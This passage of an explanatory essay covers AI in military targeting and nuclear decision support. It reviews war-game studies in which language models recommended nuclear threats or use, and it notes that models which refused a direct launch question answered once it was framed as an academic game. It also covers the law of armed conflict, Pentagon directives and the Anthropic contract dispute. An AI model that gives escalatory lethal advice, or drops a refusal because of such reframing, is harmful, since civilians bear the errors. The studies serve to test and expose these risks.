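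In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM), and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, in 58 per cent. A model can therefore look cautious on average and still occasionally give extreme advice.

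When asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same recommendation every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. The added sentences raised the rate of nuclear recommendations in three of the eight models. Seven recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, though this may reflect real differences between countries rather than an error.

The language a model is asked to reason in can also affect what it recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models an identical history of nine rounds of escalation and asked for one last decision, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part when the question was presented as a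 move in an academic game. A refusal in a safety test may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will respond to a differently worded request.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (May 2026) tested more recent models in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. GPT-5.4 went from escalating in 6.6 per cent of rounds to 13.5 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 8.2 to 16.2 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 escalated least and Kimi K2.6 most. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently, given how much these eight varied.

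### From the game to the headquarters

None of these tests reproduces the way armed forces are known to use language models. In most of them, the model acted as a national leader or chose from a fixed menu, while in Maven, language models summarise reports, answer questions and suggest courses of action. Military versions may also have different instructions and training from the models tested. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

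A model could still influence such a decision by shaping the options. Suppose an officer asks for three ways to respond to an attack on a ship, and the model suggests a small strike, a large strike and a cyberattack. A person makes the final choice, but the list doesn't include a private message to the other government. Payne's finding that the models never chose a concession matters more here than the number of simulated nuclear wars. Staff who would notice a recommendation to launch nuclear weapons could easily overlook a missing offer to talk, especially with only a few minutes to decide.

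## Who answers for a decision, and which rules apply?

An officer who approves an attack from a software-generated list has legally made the decision. The law of armed conflict does not mention AI. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but customary law binds every state and imposes much the same duties.

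*Distinction* allows attacks only on military objectives, fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* require planners to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time.

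### One building with a score of 0.90

Suppose software recommends attacking a low building on the edge of a town. It labels the building "drone workshop" and gives the label a confidence score of 0.90.

Even if the detector is well calibrated, about five of every 50 buildings with that score will be something else, such as a bakery. Distinction has to be judged for this particular building, and no treaty sets a percentage that is high enough. If there is doubt about a house, a school or another normally civilian building, the protocol requires attackers to presume that it is civilian. The Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. The reviewer therefore needs evidence about the building itself, such as a recent picture of crates of rotors at the door.

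The score does not help the commander judge proportionality, because it does not measure who would die. Suppose a separate estimate puts two people nearby at 2 a.m. and 30 at 8 a.m. Delaying the strike from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. would then raise the expected harm fifteenfold without changing the label or the score. The commander also has to judge what destroying the workshop would achieve, which depends partly on how many other workshops the enemy has.

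For precautions, the main question is whether anyone can still check. Suppose a drone could watch the building for 20 minutes. It would see customers coming and going at 80 per cent of bakeries, and at 10 per cent of workshops, because some workshops share a building with a shop. The odds before the drone looks are 9 to 1 that the building is a workshop:

*No customers: 9 × (0.9 ÷ 0.2) = 40.5 to 1, or about 98 per cent*

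*Customers: 9 × (0.1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 1.1 to 1, or about 53 per cent*

The drone would see customers about one time in six, and the officer would then have only a slightly better than even chance of being right. A workshop cannot drive away, so if a drone is free, the check is feasible and the law requires it. But when a launcher is raising its missile, the officer does not have 20 minutes to check and can see on the video what it is doing.

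### When is it reasonable to rely on the software?

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him. Commanders have always acted on reports they could not check personally, and a software recommendation can be another such report.

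A commander can question an analyst about a report but may learn nothing useful from questioning the software's score. Relying on the software is easier to defend if the staff know its error rate in similar conditions, can open the original evidence and see its date, and have made any quick checks that are still possible. Israeli officers described 20-second reviews in Gaza, which would hardly meet that standard.

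The duty to take feasible precautions may also apply to staff who configured the software months before a strike and never saw the target. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo writes that military planners choose which datasets such systems use and can have them flag old data. If planners fed the software outdated data in the Minab case, Bo argues, that would itself violate the duty. The argument is conditional because Bo wrote in March, before investigators had submitted their findings.

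### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

The main American policy on autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define that phrase. It also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, data sources that staff can audit, and screens that trained operators can readily understand.

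The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons. This produces an odd difference between a missile that chooses the workshop by itself and headquarters software that recommends the workshop to an officer:

| | Missile that selects the target | Software that recommends the target |
|---|---|---|
| Senior approval under the directive | Three senior officials, before development and again before use | None |
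| After a substantial change to the algorithm | New approval | None |
| Law of armed conflict | Applies | Applies |

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior approval, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The directive also covers weapons that suggest and rank targets for an operator, but these don't need senior approval either. The directive can therefore apply to a ranking program when it is part of a weapon but not when the same program runs on a headquarters computer.

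The Pentagon's general rules on targeting, software and AI still apply to decision support software. The department's 2020 AI principles call for technology that is traceable, reliable and governable, but they set no maximum error rate or minimum review time. Life.ru, a Russian news site citing Bloomberg, reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had updated its targeting doctrine and expected AI to play a larger role.

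Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds no clear place in the directive for AI that proposes courses of action, and recommends adding one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the software-run kill chain itself as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but the approval process suits equipment that rarely changes, not software that is updated often. A narrower rule could cover only the functions that nominate and rank targets.

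The directive may change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, or by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. The January 2023 version appears to be the latest one available to the public. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

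Congress may write its own rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to record the data and logic behind target selection and to collect reports of failures and near misses. If those rules covered headquarters software, an investigator could find out why a building had appeared on a target list. The draft gives much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

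### What states have agreed

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called since 2021 for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those designed to target people. The ICRC has not proposed a similar ban on decision-support software. It wants such software to assist human judgement without replacing it, and users to be able to question the software's output. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise opposes targeting decisions that rest solely on AI recommendations.

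The US government launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It explicitly covers decision support systems and calls for training to reduce automation bias, but it is not binding. The June memorandum puts more weight on rapid adoption, and its accountability section concerns censorship, ideological bias and surveillance, not targeting.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed, by 159 votes to two, that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. A year later another large majority supported further work towards rules on autonomous weapons, though the United States and Russia were among the few opponents. Both resolutions are recommendations, and neither sets a standard for how carefully an officer must check a machine's advice. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026,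 but states still disagree about how to define them.

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no definitions and no means of inspection. It covers only the decision, not the advice that software may produce beforehand.

American policy on this point has since become less clear. The June memorandum rescinded a 2024 Biden memorandum and its guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. A policy statement that Congress passed in December 2024 still calls for human action in carrying out such decisions. The Senate committee's draft would go further and ban the use of AI for any launch decision, though not for choosing nuclear targets.

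### Analyst, commander, state and vendor

Several people and organisations contribute to a wrongful strike, and the law treats them differently.

| | What they control | What they may have to answer for | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The label and the evidence attached to it | Neglect of duty, or a war crime if they knew the label was false | They may have followed a procedure that left no time to check |
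| Commander | Approval, review time and how staff use the software | Their own decisions, and subordinates' crimes that they should have stopped | Prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind |
| State | The whole process | Any violation by its forces | Often no court can hear the case |
| Vendor | Design, documentation and warnings | Breach of contract and, rarely, damages | Legal protection for military suppliers |

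Carelessness alone is not a war crime. Human Rights Watch counts both deliberate and reckless violations as war crimes, but lawyers dispute whether recklessness is always enough. Bo writes that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or knowledge. A commander is also responsible for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but this doctrine is hard to apply to software because a program cannot commit a crime.

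A state can be responsible even when no single person is guilty. Suppose an analyst recorded a correction in the wrong tool, a manager never connected two databases, a planner skipped an optional check and a reviewer had 90 seconds. Each mistake was modest and perhaps none was a crime, but together the state's forces failed to do everything feasible. The state then owes reparation, including compensation.

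If the staff made every feasible check and reasonably believed false information, nobody has broken the law. Crootof calls this a loophole for accidents, since victims have no right to compensation. She proposes a separate mechanism to pay them, which would also give armed forces a reason to investigate mistakes that nobody can prosecute.

Crootof also writes that American military contractors are shielded from product liability, so troops, taxpayers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. But in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected suppliers only if their equipment met reasonably precise specifications approved by the government and they had warned the government of any dangers they knew about but it did not. Software that changes every few weeks may not have specifications that precise.

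### Is it only a tool?

Calling the software a support tool has the practical advantage that one named officer answers for accepting a recommendation, because that officer can reject it. If the programmers shared the blame, officers might check the recommendation less carefully, which is the moral buffering that Dobos and colleagues describe.

A system's design can determine whether a careful officer is able to catch a mistake. Suppose 100 recommendations rest on outdated images. Reviewers catch ten of them on a screen that shows only the label and the score. The same reviewers catch 60 on a screen that also shows the date of each image. They are responsible for the 40 they missed with the date in front of them. They missed the other 50 because the first screen left out the date, and blaming them would not fix that.

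The US Navy faced a real case of this kind in 2017, when the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy prosecuted the captain, who pleaded guilty to neglect of duty. Crootof attributes the accident to a confusing navigation interface, and American transport safety investigators also found that the touch-screen controls had made errors more likely. The Navy then decided to bring back physical throttles. It was able to both hold the captain to account and change the design.

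Responsibility therefore does not lie only with the user. The user still has a duty, because a vendor's promise that the software is 95 per cent accurate does not show that it is right about a particular building. Design decisions may also be spread across several parties. One company may supply the language model, another may build the application, and military staff may set the threshold or hide the image dates to clear a crowded screen. Investigators can tell these contributions apart only if the system records which version ran, what it displayed and what the reviewer opened.

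### "Any lawful use"

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was about whether a supplier may set its own limits on military use. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military asked the model.

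In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued the AI strategy that also called for new models within 30 days of release. A section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

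The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the law, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary, said Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Having to call could lead to deaths in an emergency. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, and argued that the company might disable or alter the model during a war.

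Anthropic said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said the company had no objection to the operation in question. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

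Both positions have weaknesses. The directive permits autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic wanted a stricter rule than the government had adopted, and its terms were open to dispute. But "any lawful use" gives little guidance where the law is vague, and a supplier may know about faults that the buyer has not found. Crootof sees Anthropic's refusal as a contractor's warning that its product was unfit for a purpose. A supplier could give that warning without banning the use in its contract and leave the decision to the buyer, though the buyer could then ignore it.

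On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

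| Date in 2026 | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation while the case continued |
| 27 August | Federal district court in California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court in Washington | Ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon |

The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" models, but argued that it could not trust the company. The judge noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The court left the Pentagon free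 to choose another vendor, but found the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic illegal.

The appeals court in Washington considered a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority saw balancing the risks of a new technology as part of the secretary's job, and found that he had not exceeded his powers under that law or the Constitution. At the hearing in May, two judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, criticised Hegseth's decision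 at the hearing and dissented in September.

The two courts differed partly because they applied different laws, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

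A win for Anthropic would not necessarily bring Claude back. The June memorandum tells agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the second instruction as a requirement to drop companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

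Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous weapons and surveillance, would not have stopped a headquarters from using Claude to help choose targets, as long as an officer approved each one. The dispute over those limits did not change the rules for checking a machine's advice.
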